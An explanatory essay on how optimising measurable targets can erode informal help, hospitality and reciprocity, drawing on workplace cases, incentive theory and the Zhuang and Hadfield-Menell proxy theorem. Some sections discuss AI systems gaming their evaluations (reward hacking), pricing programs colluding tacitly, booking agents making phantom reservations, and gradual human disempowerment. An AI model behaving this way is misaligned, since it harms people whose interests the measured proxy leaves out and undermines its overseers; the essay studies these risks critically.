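# How optimising measurable metrics can erode informal social coordination

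## Informal coordination, metrics, and how one can damage the other

Much of the help that people give one another leaves no record, so an organisation that manages by its records can damage that help unintentionally. In *The Worst Programmer I Know*, the software consultant Dan North describes a large bank that decided to score its programmers individually. Because people can easily inflate counts of lines of code or bugs found, the bank counted "stories", the pieces of work that a software team delivers because the business wants them. One programmer, Tim Mackinnon, scored zero week after week because he never put his name against a story. He spent his days sitting with one teammate after another, guiding the less experienced towards a solution with questions and trading ideas with the senior ones. The department manager wanted to replace him, but North refused and invited the manager to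 come and watch. The team kept Mackinnon and dropped the individual scores in favour of tracking what it delivered as a whole.

North admires the colleague he describes, and he gives no figures for the team's output with and without that colleague. Still, the zero was correct, nobody had cheated, and the bank had picked its metric with some care.

### Three kinds of informal coordination

Informal social coordination means people adjusting to and helping one another through habit, norm and acquaintance, without a contract, an instruction or a record. Two drivers who take turns at a narrow bridge are coordinating in this way, and so was Mackinnon. Organisational psychologists study the workplace version as "organisational citizenship behaviour", a term Smith, Organ and Near introduced in 1983. *Work Motivation and Organizational Citizenship Behaviors* gives their definition as discretionary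 conduct that the formal reward system does not directly recognise and that, added up over many people, helps the organisation function.

Mutual aid is unpaid help among peers, usually given in the expectation of help in turn. Returning a favour or a concession is called reciprocity. How much people's willingness to help depends on expected returns varies, and Korsgaard et al. (2008) found that these returns were important for people who are not much oriented towards others. A workplace where colleagues come and go too fast to repay favours could therefore lose some of its mutual aid even if nobody became less kind.

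Informal information exchange is the passing of advice, warnings and know-how outside official channels. News of job openings often travels this way, but people who want a job have a reason to keep the opening to themselves. Ideas for India's *Competitive jobseekers* (2024) describes an experiment with college students in Mumbai, which found that this incentive lowered the overall quality of both applicants and hires. This hurt the employer, but no employer would have had a record of the conversations that didn't take place.

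Hospitality is giving a visitor or stranger more time and attention than any transaction requires, as when a shopkeeper lets someone wait out the rain inside. Because the guest may never return, hospitality depends less on reciprocity and more on custom.

### What it means to optimise a metric

A metric is a number that someone uses to judge or steer performance, such as rooms cleaned, minutes per round or questions answered. To optimise a metric is to look for the course of action that gives the best number. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that most current AI methods consist of optimising metrics. Under a standard definition of machine learning, a program learns from experience *E* at tasks *T* if its performance, measured by *P*, improves with *E*. Training a neural network means finding settings θ of its internal parameters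 that reduce a cost function *J*(θ), a single number that is high when the network does badly. The training procedure repeatedly computes *J* and shifts θ a little in the direction that lowers it.

Anything *J* omits has no influence on the result. Suppose a program schedules shifts for a repair workshop to minimise *J*, the total number of paid minutes. One rota uses 2,400 minutes. Another uses 2,430 because an experienced mechanic and a newcomer overlap for half an hour, during which the newcomer learns to free a seized bolt. The program selects the first rota. It would do so even if the difference were one minute, and however much the newcomer learned, because learning is not a term in *J*.

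People optimise less thoroughly, but a target affects them in the same way. *Goal Setting and Monetary Incentives* (Wright) reviews a large body of research in which difficult, specific goals raised performance, partly because people with a goal attend to whatever serves it and ignore the rest. A number can have this effect even without a reward attached. *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (Austin, 1996) separates motivational measurement, which managers intend as a spur, from informational measurement, which is meant only to tell them what is going on. Workers know that the same figure can serve either purpose, and unless they trust their managers to an unusual degree, they prepare for it to be used to appraise them, so a dashboard can become a target even if nobody announces one.

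### Goodhart's law, and the loss it does not describe

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart put the idea forward in 1975. Central banks in several countries had looked for monetary quantities with a stable relationship to inflation and made targets of them, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, whose classification Thomas and Uminsky summarise, distinguish four ways for this to happen:

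- The number differs somewhat from the goal, so that choosing the highest scores partly means choosing the largest errors.
- The number follows the goal over the ordinary range and parts from it at the extremes.
- The two move together without one causing the other, so that pushing on the number does nothing for the goal.
- People game the number.

In each of these cases, the metric stops tracking what its designers intended. V. F. Ridgway collected early cases in 1956. Martin's summary of Ridgway's paper describes public employment interviewers whose superiors judged them by how many interviews they held. The interviewers kept interviews short and placed very few applicants in jobs.

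A metric can also stay accurate while something it doesn't measure is lost. English hospitals in the 2000s, which had waiting-time targets for their emergency departments, provide examples of both this problem and inaccurate figures. Official figures showed 90% of patients waiting less than four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed by researchers reported waiting that long or less. Some hospitals also cancelled scheduled operations to move staff into the emergency room. This may well have shortened emergency waits, but even an accurate record of those waits would have left out the patients whose operations were cancelled. Thomas and Uminsky, following an earlier study of the hospitals, call this an "output distortion", a term that goes back to work on Soviet production targets.

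Most damage to informal coordination comes from incomplete targets, which count some of the things people value and leave out others. Under conditions that a formal model can state exactly, optimising hard for an incomplete target lowers total value. When a metric has instead stopped tracking what it was meant to measure, the remedy is a better measurement of the same thing. That would have helped the employment office, which could have counted placements, but even a better count of stories would have left out Mackinnon's afternoons.

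The distinction between the two failures depends on what the number is meant to measure. Mackinnon's zero was a clear case of Goodhart's law if the bank meant stories to measure everything a programmer contributes, but it was accurate if the bank meant them to measure finished work under a programmer's own name.

An experiment shows the loss without this ambiguity. Wright et al. (1993), in *Productivity and Extra-Role Behavior*, gave 154 people a 20-minute order-processing task with an easy, moderate or difficult goal. Each person received either a flat rate or a bonus for reaching the goal. While they worked, a confederate posing as a co-worker tried to get their help. Harder goals went with higher output. Among people committed to their goals, harder goals also went with less helping, and helping was lowest when a difficult goal came with a bonus. This effect did not depend on anyone falsifying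 the order count.

Spending twenty minutes with a stranger is very different from working with colleagues, who may later return a favour. The experiment measured willingness to help on one occasion, so it could not measure whether an established habit of helping erodes. Wright thinks that the effect carries over to workplaces, and quotes a management textbook's example in which lending a truck to a colleague makes a superintendent's monthly cost sheet look worse, though the firm as a whole may profit.

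### Scott's argument that plans depend on what they leave out

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott gives a reason to expect such losses to matter even to the people who set the targets. He describes how states make societies "legible" by arranging land and population in standard forms that a central office can record and monitor, using tools such as permanent surnames, uniform weights and land registers. Scott compares the results to abridged maps, which show only the parts of a society that interest officials. Officials can then use the force of law to remake the society to fit the map.

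His model case is the scientific forestry that developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. The state valued a forest almost entirely by one number, the yearly revenue from its timber. That number left out the leaves that villagers fed to cattle, the bark they used for medicine and tanning, the grazing and the charcoal-burning. Foresters went on to grow trees of a single species and age in geometric stands. Severe ecological damage followed, and where foresters had applied this method most rigorously, people eventually had to try to restore some of the lost variety.

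In human affairs, such schemes leave out, above all, local practical knowledge, which belongs to particular people and places and is hard to write down. Scott calls it *metis*, a Greek word for the resourcefulness of Odysseus. According to an article from the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, people use it in situations that are broadly similar but never identical and that call for quick, practised adjustment. Riding a bicycle is a familiar example, since no written instructions would enable a beginner to ride at the first attempt.

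Scott argues that formal order always depends to some degree on informal processes that it does not recognise and cannot create or maintain alone. He gives the example of a work-to-rule strike, in which employees follow every regulation and do only what their job descriptions require, and work slows drastically. In a long dispute at Caterpillar, the equipment manufacturer, workers returned to the procedures that the company's engineers had specified, giving up the quicker methods they had devised on the job over the years. They knew that this would slow production and lower quality.

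The strike is good evidence that production depends on unrecorded conduct in general, but it does not show which habits the work could do without. It is also evidence only about conduct that affects what the organisation counts. If mechanics stop teaching newcomers, repairs will eventually take longer and somebody will notice. But a shopkeeper who stops letting strangers wait out the rain may never see takings fall. Hospitality can therefore disappear while the metric keeps improving indefinitely, and someone watching the metric could not use Scott's argument to predict the loss.

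Scott denies making a blanket case against planning, and he grants that practical knowledge is often bound up with domination, monopoly and exclusion. The political scientist David Laitin objected that Scott's evidence was selective, since an author who can choose from all of history can always find confirming cases. Russell Hardin blamed the failures of Soviet collective farms, which Scott also discusses, on bad incentives rather than the neglect of local knowledge.

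Researchers also disagree about how much of this knowledge can be written down. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) accepts that reciprocity and mutual adaptation rely on implicit norms, which optimised reward functions alone do not fully reveal. But it proposes that a small set of quantifiable principles may capture them. If so, designers could add some of what they now leave out to the objective. This would probably help much more with drivers at a bridge than with the seized bolt.

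### Four routes from a metric to a loss

Optimisation can leave people too little time to help each other informally. Answering a colleague's question takes minutes, and when every minute counts towards a target, the helper has to either fall behind on the target or give up break time.

Optimisation can also remove the occasions for informal coordination. Under the cheaper rota, the mechanic and the newcomer are as willing to cooperate as ever, but they no longer meet. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), a paper critical of AI systems that optimise unilaterally, observes that optimising for efficiency may restructure routines. This can reduce informal contact, because much of it is a by-product of routines that nobody designed for that purpose.

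Attaching a price, a score or monitoring to an act can also weaken the social reason for doing it. Economists and psychologists call this crowding out and have tested it in experiments. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a broader version, in which intelligent systems strengthen some norms by consistently rewarding certain behaviour and discourage others through automated monitoring. A change of motive is easy to confuse with a shortage of time. In the order-processing experiment, everyone had the same 20 minutes, yet people with difficult goals helped least when a bonus depended on the result, so lack of time cannot be the whole explanation.

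Finally, the people who sustained the practice may leave, because the metric makes them look useless or because the work no longer suits them. The bank nearly lost Mackinnon this way. If it had replaced him and dropped its scores a year later, his teammates would have regained their time and motives, but he would still have been gone.

### What to ask of each case

Each of these routes should have different effects, and a few questions help to tell them apart and to judge whether a metric caused the damage at all.

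- What did the system optimise? The declared aim and the number in use are often different. At the bank the aim was business value and the number was stories.
- Did the metric improve? If it did not, the scheme simply failed, and there is no gain to set against the loss.
- What did people lose, and how does anyone know? Informal conduct leaves no baseline figures from before the system arrived, so researchers have to rely on memory, on watching, or on experiments.
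- Who bore the loss? In the English hospitals it fell partly on patients waiting for surgery, whom the emergency target did not cover.
- Did the practice return when someone removed the system? A prompt return points to time or motive. If it stays away, the people who kept it up may have gone, or the habit may have died in the meantime.
- What else could explain the change? Staff turnover, falling demand, a new competitor or a pandemic can thin out informal contact with no help from any metric, and firms often bring in new software at just the moments when such things are happening.

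## Why optimising an incomplete target can lower total value

A worker has ten hours to divide between tasks that the employer counts and helping colleagues, which the employer does not count. If the worker spends *d* hours on counted tasks and *h* hours helping, then *d* + *h* = 10. In this example, the true value of the day is √*d* + √*h*. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so the first hour of either activity does more good than the ninth.

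| Counted hours | Helping hours | True value | Loss from the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | none |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 5% |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 11% |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 29% |

Suppose the worker starts with five hours of counted work and five hours of helping, then does whatever raises the count. The count doubles and value falls by 29%. Moving the first three hours from helping to counted work lowers value by only 5%, which a manager could easily miss. Moving the last two accounts for more than four-fifths of the loss.

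Value is also 4.24 for a worker who starts with two counted hours and eight hours of helping, but in this case pressure to raise the count increases value until the worker spends five hours on each. Up to that point, the employer would be right to think the target was working. Value then falls while the count keeps rising at the same rate, so the employer can't tell from the count when to stop.

This result depends on the square roots. If value were *d* + *h*, an hour would add the same value on any task, so moving all ten hours to counted tasks would not lower the total.

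### The general theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a much more general result. Its model has a human who wants a better world and a robot that changes it. They stand for any designer and any AI system. The state of the world, *s*, is a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute the human cares about. The human's utility, *U*(*s*), is continuous and rises when any attribute rises. Only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible. *C* also rises with every attribute, so once *C*(*s*) reaches 0, more of one attribute means less of another. No attribute can fall below its floor, *b*. For the ten-hour worker, *L* is 2, *C* is *d* + *h* − 10, and both floors are zero.

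The human cannot write down everything that matters, so the robot receives a proxy utility function that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step, passing only through possible states. The proxy eventually reaches its highest attainable value or, if there is none, grows without limit. The human knows nothing else about how the robot will behave.

Their Theorem 1 applies when the world reaches a stable state. For any continuous, strictly increasing proxy that omits some attributes, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly to make room for raising an attribute in the proxy, so it would not have finished optimising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this outcome need not be bad, since the minimum may be tolerable.

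Theorem 2 is the main result. They call optimisation *u*-costly if driving the proxy to its limit is bound to bring utility down to *u* or lower. (If the proxy only approaches its limit now and again, utility has to keep dropping back to about *u* or lower.) The theorem states that two things are equivalent:

- For every utility level *u*, the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* is compact, which means closed and bounded.
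- For every *u*, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy with *J* < *L* attributes, and every attribute *k* that the proxy omits, there is a number *B* such that optimisation is *u*-costly whenever the floor of *k* lies below *B*.

Compactness here means, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a sufficient condition based on each attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility it adds per unit of the constraint it uses up, or (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ)/(∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ). The set is compact if *U* and *C* are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, if every attribute uses at least some fixed minimum of the constraint per unit, and if each attribute's sensitivity never increases and tends to zero as the attribute grows.

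The "arbitrarily low overall utility" in the paper's abstract is possible only if the requirement about the floor is met. The ten-hour worker cannot help for less than zero hours, so value cannot fall below 3.16. Whether informal coordination has a low floor is an empirical question. Colleagues who stop helping are at zero, but colleagues who mislead one another are below it. People who hide what they know from rivals, as the Mumbai jobseekers had reason to do, may also be below zero.

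Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimises the proxy, utility rises, levels off and then falls, and the same happens with any other pair of attributes. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. Fully optimising the proxy raises revenue and engagement quality to about 7.07 each and reduces the other two to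 zero, so utility ends at about 14.1, lower than it began.

Neither this calculation nor the theorem is evidence that a given platform or employer satisfies the assumptions. The paper cites other work for the claim that ranking by engagement has contributed to clickbait and polarisation, and has no data of its own to support it.

### What the designer can do about it

One remedy is to build a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. If the proxy is the true utility function with those attributes fixed at their starting values, it follows almost immediately that any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. Such a robot is difficult to build because it would have to avoid disturbing a long list of things that nobody has told it about, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard.

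The human can also check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This doesn't help with a robot that might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, where the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which sacrifices omitted attributes only in exchange for gains in the proxy. They also assume that *U* is concave, that *C* is convex and that both are smooth. If the human then puts the *J* most sensitive attributes into the proxy, any small enough improvement in the proxy also improves utility. The human can repeat this as long as the *J* + 1 most sensitive attributes are not all equally sensitive, provided the robot moves slowly enough between checks. For a worker who starts at two counted hours and eight hours of helping, this would mean rewarding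 counted work until the worker reaches five hours of each, where the two sensitivities are equal.

The process reaches the best possible state when both remedies are used together. At each step, the proxy contains the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed.

But changing the target relies on a human who sees the whole state of the world at each check, which is an awkward assumption when conduct leaves no record. A manager who could see on a screen that helping had dropped to two hours would have little need for a theorem to spot the problem. And once helping has become the more sensitive attribute, the method requires a target on helping, so somebody would have to start measuring it. The remaining option is to slow down and go and look, as North invited the department manager to do at the bank.

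### Why a flat wage can beat a bonus

Economists had reached a related conclusion about people thirty years earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well. Their leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents replied that teachers would drop whatever the tests left out, such as encouraging curiosity, and that a fixed wage would be better.

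In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks at some private cost, and the wage is a fixed sum plus a bonus rate α times the measured result. Suppose the employer can measure task 1 exactly and task 2 not at all. If both tasks still get some effort, the best bonus rate for task 1 is then

α = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂)

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ comes from the worker's private costs, and gives the amount of effort that disappears from task 2 for each extra unit on task 1. So the bonus should equal the value of the counted work minus the value of the uncounted work that it displaces, which can be zero or even negative. If the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, a positive rate should be lower still.

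Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home-repair contractor whose customer can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that the job is worthless without those unmeasured qualities, that an hour of work is equally demanding whichever task it goes to, and that the contractor will willingly work a certain number of hours without a bonus. Among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a multiple of the measured result, the best one then has no bonus. On a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are divided and can divide them as the customer wants. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the contractor to spend every hour on finishing on time.

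The same thing happens to the ten-hour worker. On a flat wage, the worker can agree to split the day evenly between counted work and helping, for a value of 4.47. The smallest bonus on counted work moves all ten hours to counted work. A bigger bonus might lengthen the day, but with no helping, value is only √*d*, so the worker would have to work 20 hours to match the value under the flat wage.

Real people are not perfectly indifferent. Someone who likes helping, or who would feel ashamed to refuse, will not stop helping for a penny. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that fits their theory but does not test it very directly. Electronics firms tended to use their own salaried sales staff, rather than independent agents, where each person's sales were hard to measure. In fast food, franchise holders keep at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned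 branches of the same chain typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. These patterns could also have other explanations.

They also warn against rewarding people for individual projects when those people share team work and each person's contribution to it is hard to assess. The bank did something close to this with its programmers. In another of their models, the employer does best by dividing up the jobs, giving one person the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and somebody else the hard-to-measure ones. Mackinnon's job, with nothing countable in it, looked rather like the second person's. But dividing jobs this way works only for help that can be separated from ordinary work, and a good deal of help consists of one busy person interrupting what they are doing for another.

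A flat wage does not guarantee a sociable workplace either. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that employers who cannot reward performance have more reason to ban private activities during working hours, including some that are worth more than others they would allow. Their example is a ban on personal calls, but an employer could also ban chatting, through which colleagues pass on plenty of advice.

### Three ways the arguments can fail

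The argument holds only if helping and counted work compete. Economists call such activities substitutes: effort on one makes effort on the other more costly. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) contrasts these with complements, where effort on one makes the other less costly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out the case in which more helping leaves room for more counted output, because their *C* rises with every attribute. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for complements in the worker's costs, in which case *C*₁₂ is negative and the best bonus on counted work goes up.

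Suppose that each hour of helping makes every counted hour 20% more productive, perhaps because colleagues return the favour. Counted output is now *d* × (1 + 0.2*h*). Ten counted hours still produce 10, but seven and a half counted hours and two and a half hours of helping produce 11.25, so a worker who cares only about the count will choose that split. If value is the square root of counted output plus √*h*, the loss is about 9% instead of 29%. The worker still helps too little, since the best split includes more than five and a half hours of helping.

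This protection works only if the return from helping appears in the helper's own count soon enough. The afternoons Mackinnon spent helping colleagues raised their scores but left his at zero. A team score would have included that benefit, and the bank's team switched to one. But even a team score would not reflect a newcomer's progress until the newcomer had become useful.

Slack also protects helping. If the counted tasks run out after seven hours, the worker can spend the remaining three helping colleagues without lowering the count. Value is then 4.38, only 2% below the best. A factory with spare capacity or a shop on a quiet afternoon may be in this position. However, slack is vulnerable because it looks like waste to whoever is minimising cost. A scheduling program that minimises paid minutes will cut the three idle hours, as the repair-shop program cut the half-hour in which the mechanic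 and the newcomer overlapped. The theorem doesn't allow for lasting slack either, since it assumes the robot continues until the proxy can rise no further.

That assumption is the weakest point if the optimiser is mild. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument to AI agents and add a number λ, from 0 to 1, that measures how far an agent follows its evaluation instead of what its designer values. They prove that for any λ strictly between those limits, an agent with limited resources puts too little effort into qualities that nobody evaluates. They conclude that this distortion is structural and that no training method will remove it.

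The size of the distortion depends on λ. Suppose the ten-hour worker follows Wang and Huang's formula, and the evaluation weights counted work exactly as its true value does. At λ = 0.5, the worker chooses eight counted hours and two of helping, and total value is 5% below its maximum. At λ = 0.9 the loss is 23%, and at λ = 0.1 it is about a seventh of one per cent, too small to detect. So even if the distortion is inevitable, it may not matter much. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation, and employers could try the same comparison with employees.

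Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI agents acquire more tools. Each pair of tools that work together adds something that could go wrong, so the number of things worth checking grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, and budgets for checking are unlikely to keep up. Similarly, an office of twenty employees needs twenty individual scores but has 190 pairs of people who might or might not help each other. Wang and Huang conclude that the distortion gets steadily worse, but their proof doesn't fully support this. It relies on their earlier result, which shows that some distortion exists but not that it increases as the share of unchecked qualities goes up.

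*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works, including one by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, that discuss limiting an AI system's optimisation power when its objective may be wrong. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, highlighted their paper, and a comment under that issue argues that maximising expected utility is a poor model for the AI systems people would build by default. This seems fair for much workplace software, which nudges and ranks without pushing anything to its limit. It is less reassuring where a bonus or a dismissal depends on the number, because people then optimise the number themselves.

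### When every machine does what its user wants

Even a machine that gives its user exactly what the user wants might damage informal coordination. Jonker (2023) argues in *Automation, Alignment, and the Cooperative Interface* that this can happen because machines are also part of the setting in which people deal with one another. This setting, which he calls the cooperative interface, includes the norms, practices and technologies that determine what chances people have to cooperate and in what style.

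At a road junction, the interface consists of turn signals, clear windscreens, the road layout and the traffic rules. Drivers at a four-way stop have to work out among themselves who goes first, while traffic lights remove that need. Experiments with self-driving cars have examined how automation affects giving way. In an office, the interface includes doors. An open door is an invitation because the colleague inside could have shut it. Open-plan offices remove that signal, and Jonker cites a study which found that people in them talked less face to face and sent more electronic messages.

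Jonker's central claim is only that a technology's alignment with our preferences does not guarantee a good effect on the cooperative interface. One possible counterexample is enough to show this, and it can be invented. Imagined tenants, ten in all, share a laundry room and arrange their turns by knocking on one another's doors. An app then lets them book slots instead, which saves each user trouble worth 3. Each tenant who stops knocking makes the building a little less neighbourly, a loss of 1 for each of the ten, including that tenant. Whatever the others do, a tenant gains 3 and loses 1 by using the app. If all ten use it, each gains 3 and loses 10, even though the app does exactly what each of them asked.

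This is a collective action problem, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) predicts the same problem among AI assistants that each serve a particular user. The best overall outcome may require the assistants to cooperate, but each can gain more for its own user by not cooperating while the others do.

An obvious objection to what Jonker calls "social alignment" is that it is ordinary alignment with cooperation among the goals, because a properly aligned system would take neighbourliness into account if people value it. Jonker replies that even if the objection is right, alignment researchers have mostly neglected these questions, so a separate name is useful. He also replies that alignment research studies how to engineer a system, whereas the damage may come from how people and institutions respond to it. People also form and revise their goals by cooperating, so a designer cannot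 consult all of those goals in advance. The second reply is more interesting, but it gives a reason to investigate social alignment without showing how much damage there is to find.

Jonker conjectures that automation reduces the need for close personal relationships within an industry, and that people's dealings with AI systems will change the norms they apply to each other. He says he has confirmed neither. His main example for the first conjecture is financial trading. In the open pits of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, traders had to catch a broker's eye, and reputation and reciprocity mattered a lot. Today people trade through anonymous order books, and algorithms account for about half the volume on American exchanges.

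Something was clearly lost when trading moved from the pits to electronic markets, but it is hard to say how much of it was worth keeping. The pits favoured tall people who could shout, while the new markets are open to anyone with a network connection. It is also unclear whether AI caused the change, since electronic trading began in the 1980s. Jonker grants that the writers he relies on for a similar shift in advertising do not directly link it to AI. He also does not claim that more cooperation is always better. Many more people coordinate their work on an assembly line than in a craft workshop, but they have fewer chances to talk.

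### Claims about whole societies

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this kind of worry to economies, cultures and states. It argues that these systems serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so have to accommodate them. If AI can do what those people do, the systems will no longer depend on them and may stop accommodating them. Competition then makes it difficult for firms and states to hold back, because those that do lose ground to those that don't. If that is right, the mild optimiser in the ten-hour example may not stay mild for long.

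Their argument bears on informal coordination because much of that coordination also rests on people needing each other. Neighbours who borrow tools from each other, for example, have a reason to stay on good terms. Kulveit and colleagues note that people rarely get unlimited patience, affection and understanding from one another, and that AI systems can supply these readily, along with mentoring and therapy on a scale that no human providers could match. They do not regard a world full of AI companions and advisers as obviously bad in itself, but they fear that people in it would have less power to steer their culture. National income is an incomplete target here, as the count was, because they expect that it could grow strongly while people's influence over the economy shrank.

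Almost all of this rests on argument rather than direct evidence. Kulveit and colleagues present historical examples and some statistics, such as labour receiving around 60% of American national income for over a century. This evidence makes it plausible that institutions depend on people, but it cannot show what institutions will do once that dependence ends because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has ever seen that happen.

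Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the most substantial objection. He finds such scenarios technologically deterministic because every feedback loop in them makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In the past, people have interpreted new technologies, organised against them and changed their course. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that people may fail to coordinate because economic pressure spills over into politics and culture, where resistance would have to come from. Their reply is also untested. Jedlička seems to have the better case on jobs and political rights, where the losers know what they have lost and have organisations to fight for it. His case is weaker for unrecorded help, because people seldom campaign to restore something they barely noticed.

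The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of "enfeeblement", in which people hand over so much work to machines that they lose the knowledge to run their own civilisation. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) argues that the greater danger is losing the capacity to care, which he treats as a set of skills that need practice rather than a feeling. These skills are being open to what matters, putting it into words, committing oneself without guarantees, and coordinating commitments with others. When an AI system handles someone's scheduling and messages, that person makes fewer requests and promises, and repairs fewer misunderstandings. Rousse fears that trust will decay along with the skills, and uses Jonker's idea of the cooperative interface to describe the loss.

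He has no data, and he most needs it to show that people who practise less lose the ability. That is plausible for someone who never has to apologise for a missed meeting, but someone whom software spares thirty messages about a date may spend the saved time with the people concerned, which is the slack argument again. A broader survey of the evidence, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, concludes that AI "neither consistently erodes nor consistently strengthens cooperation". In one study it describes, a cooperative bot got less cooperation from people once they learned it was a bot. Other work found that people who delegate decisions to artificial agents can behave more generously under some conditions and less honestly under others. Such findings count against any claim of a uniform decline, but they have less bearing on whether a habit among colleagues or neighbours wears away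 over several years.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* comes closest to the formal arguments. A system can match its specification perfectly, including the values in it, and still make things worse, because other people and programs adapt to it. In the paper's invented opening scenario, AI booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, restaurants overbook in response, and hundreds of people cannot dine although tables are empty. The paper also cites real cases, such as pricing programs that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, but none of them concerns informal help.

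The paper also answers the objection that competition alone will produce cooperative AI because users and regulators will reject anything else. It argues that selection favours cooperation only under certain conditions, including that the same parties meet repeatedly, can recognise each other, and can build reputations and punish cheats. These conditions fail when AI systems work anonymously or through intermediaries, as they often do. The conditions help in judging particular cases, because one can check whether people still meet the same people after the software is introduced. But they cannot fully explain informal coordination, since drivers also wave through strangers they will probably never meet again.

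## Drivers who stop giving way when the car steers for them

Giving way on the road is one of the few kinds of informal coordination that researchers have reproduced and then deliberately disrupted in an experiment. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) describes how pairs of strangers drove small robot cars towards each other on a single-lane road. Some cars had a device that steered them out of the way at the last moment. Drivers without any such aid sometimes learned to take turns giving way. Drivers who had only this device never did, but they arrived sooner, crashed less and earned more money. Because the device was assigned at random, it almost certainly caused the change, but it is much harder to say whether the change was harmful.

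### The game of chicken

The experiment is a version of the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can go straight or swerve. Let *b* be what a driver gains from a clear run, and let *c* be the cost of swerving in time and effort, which is less than *b*. One driver's payoffs are then:

| Your choice | The other driver goes straight | The other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
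| Go straight | 0 (crash) | *b* |
| Swerve | *b* − *c* | *b* − *c* |

Each driver's best choice depends on what the other does, so a single meeting has no obvious solution. Over many meetings, they can take turns giving way. Suppose *b* is 10 and *c* is 4. If both swerve every time, each gets 6. If they alternate, each gets 10 in one round and 6 in the next, an average of 8. But one driver has to give way first, without knowing whether the other will return the favour.

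Automatic steering changes the payoffs only when both drivers go straight. The cars then swerve by themselves, and each driver gets *b* − *c*\*, where *c*\* is the loss from the automatic swerve. A last-moment swerve wastes little time, so suppose *c*\* is 3. Going straight then gives a driver 10 if the other swerves and 7 if the other doesn't, while swerving gives 6 in either case. Drivers who care only about the payoff will therefore both go straight and get 7 each, although alternating would still give them an average of 8.

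Shirado and colleagues call the new game a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player gains by not cooperating but both would be better off if they cooperated. The name fits only loosely, because in the standard game two players who cooperate in a single round do better than two who don't. Here, two drivers who both swerve get 6 each, and two who both go straight get 7. Cooperating beats both going straight only if the drivers take turns, and only if *c*\* is more than half of *c*. If the automatic swerve cost 1, two drivers going straight would get 9 each, and they would earn less by taking turns.

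### Three hundred drivers on a toy road

The 300 participants, all in the United States, joined through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each drove a real robot car about 65 millimetres long from a web browser, watching the road through a camera on the car. Leaving the road cut the car's speed by 75%. Each round offered a bonus that started at $1.50 and shrank over time, and a driver who crashed or took more than 30 seconds got nothing. Partners stayed together for ten rounds.

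The main experiment used 240 of these people and four kinds of car. Manual cars gave a warning when something was close ahead. Cars with automatic braking also stopped once at a fixed distance, and the driver then had to decide what to do. Cars with automatic steering left the road by themselves if the driver kept going after the warning. The fourth kind had both aids. Half the pairs with each kind of car could also send two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", which the other driver saw only while the sender's car was in view. Partners always had the same equipment and knew it.

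This made eight conditions of 15 pairs each. The table shows the share of rounds in which one driver gave way as part of a turn-taking sequence.

| Car | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both aids | 5.3% | 5.3% |

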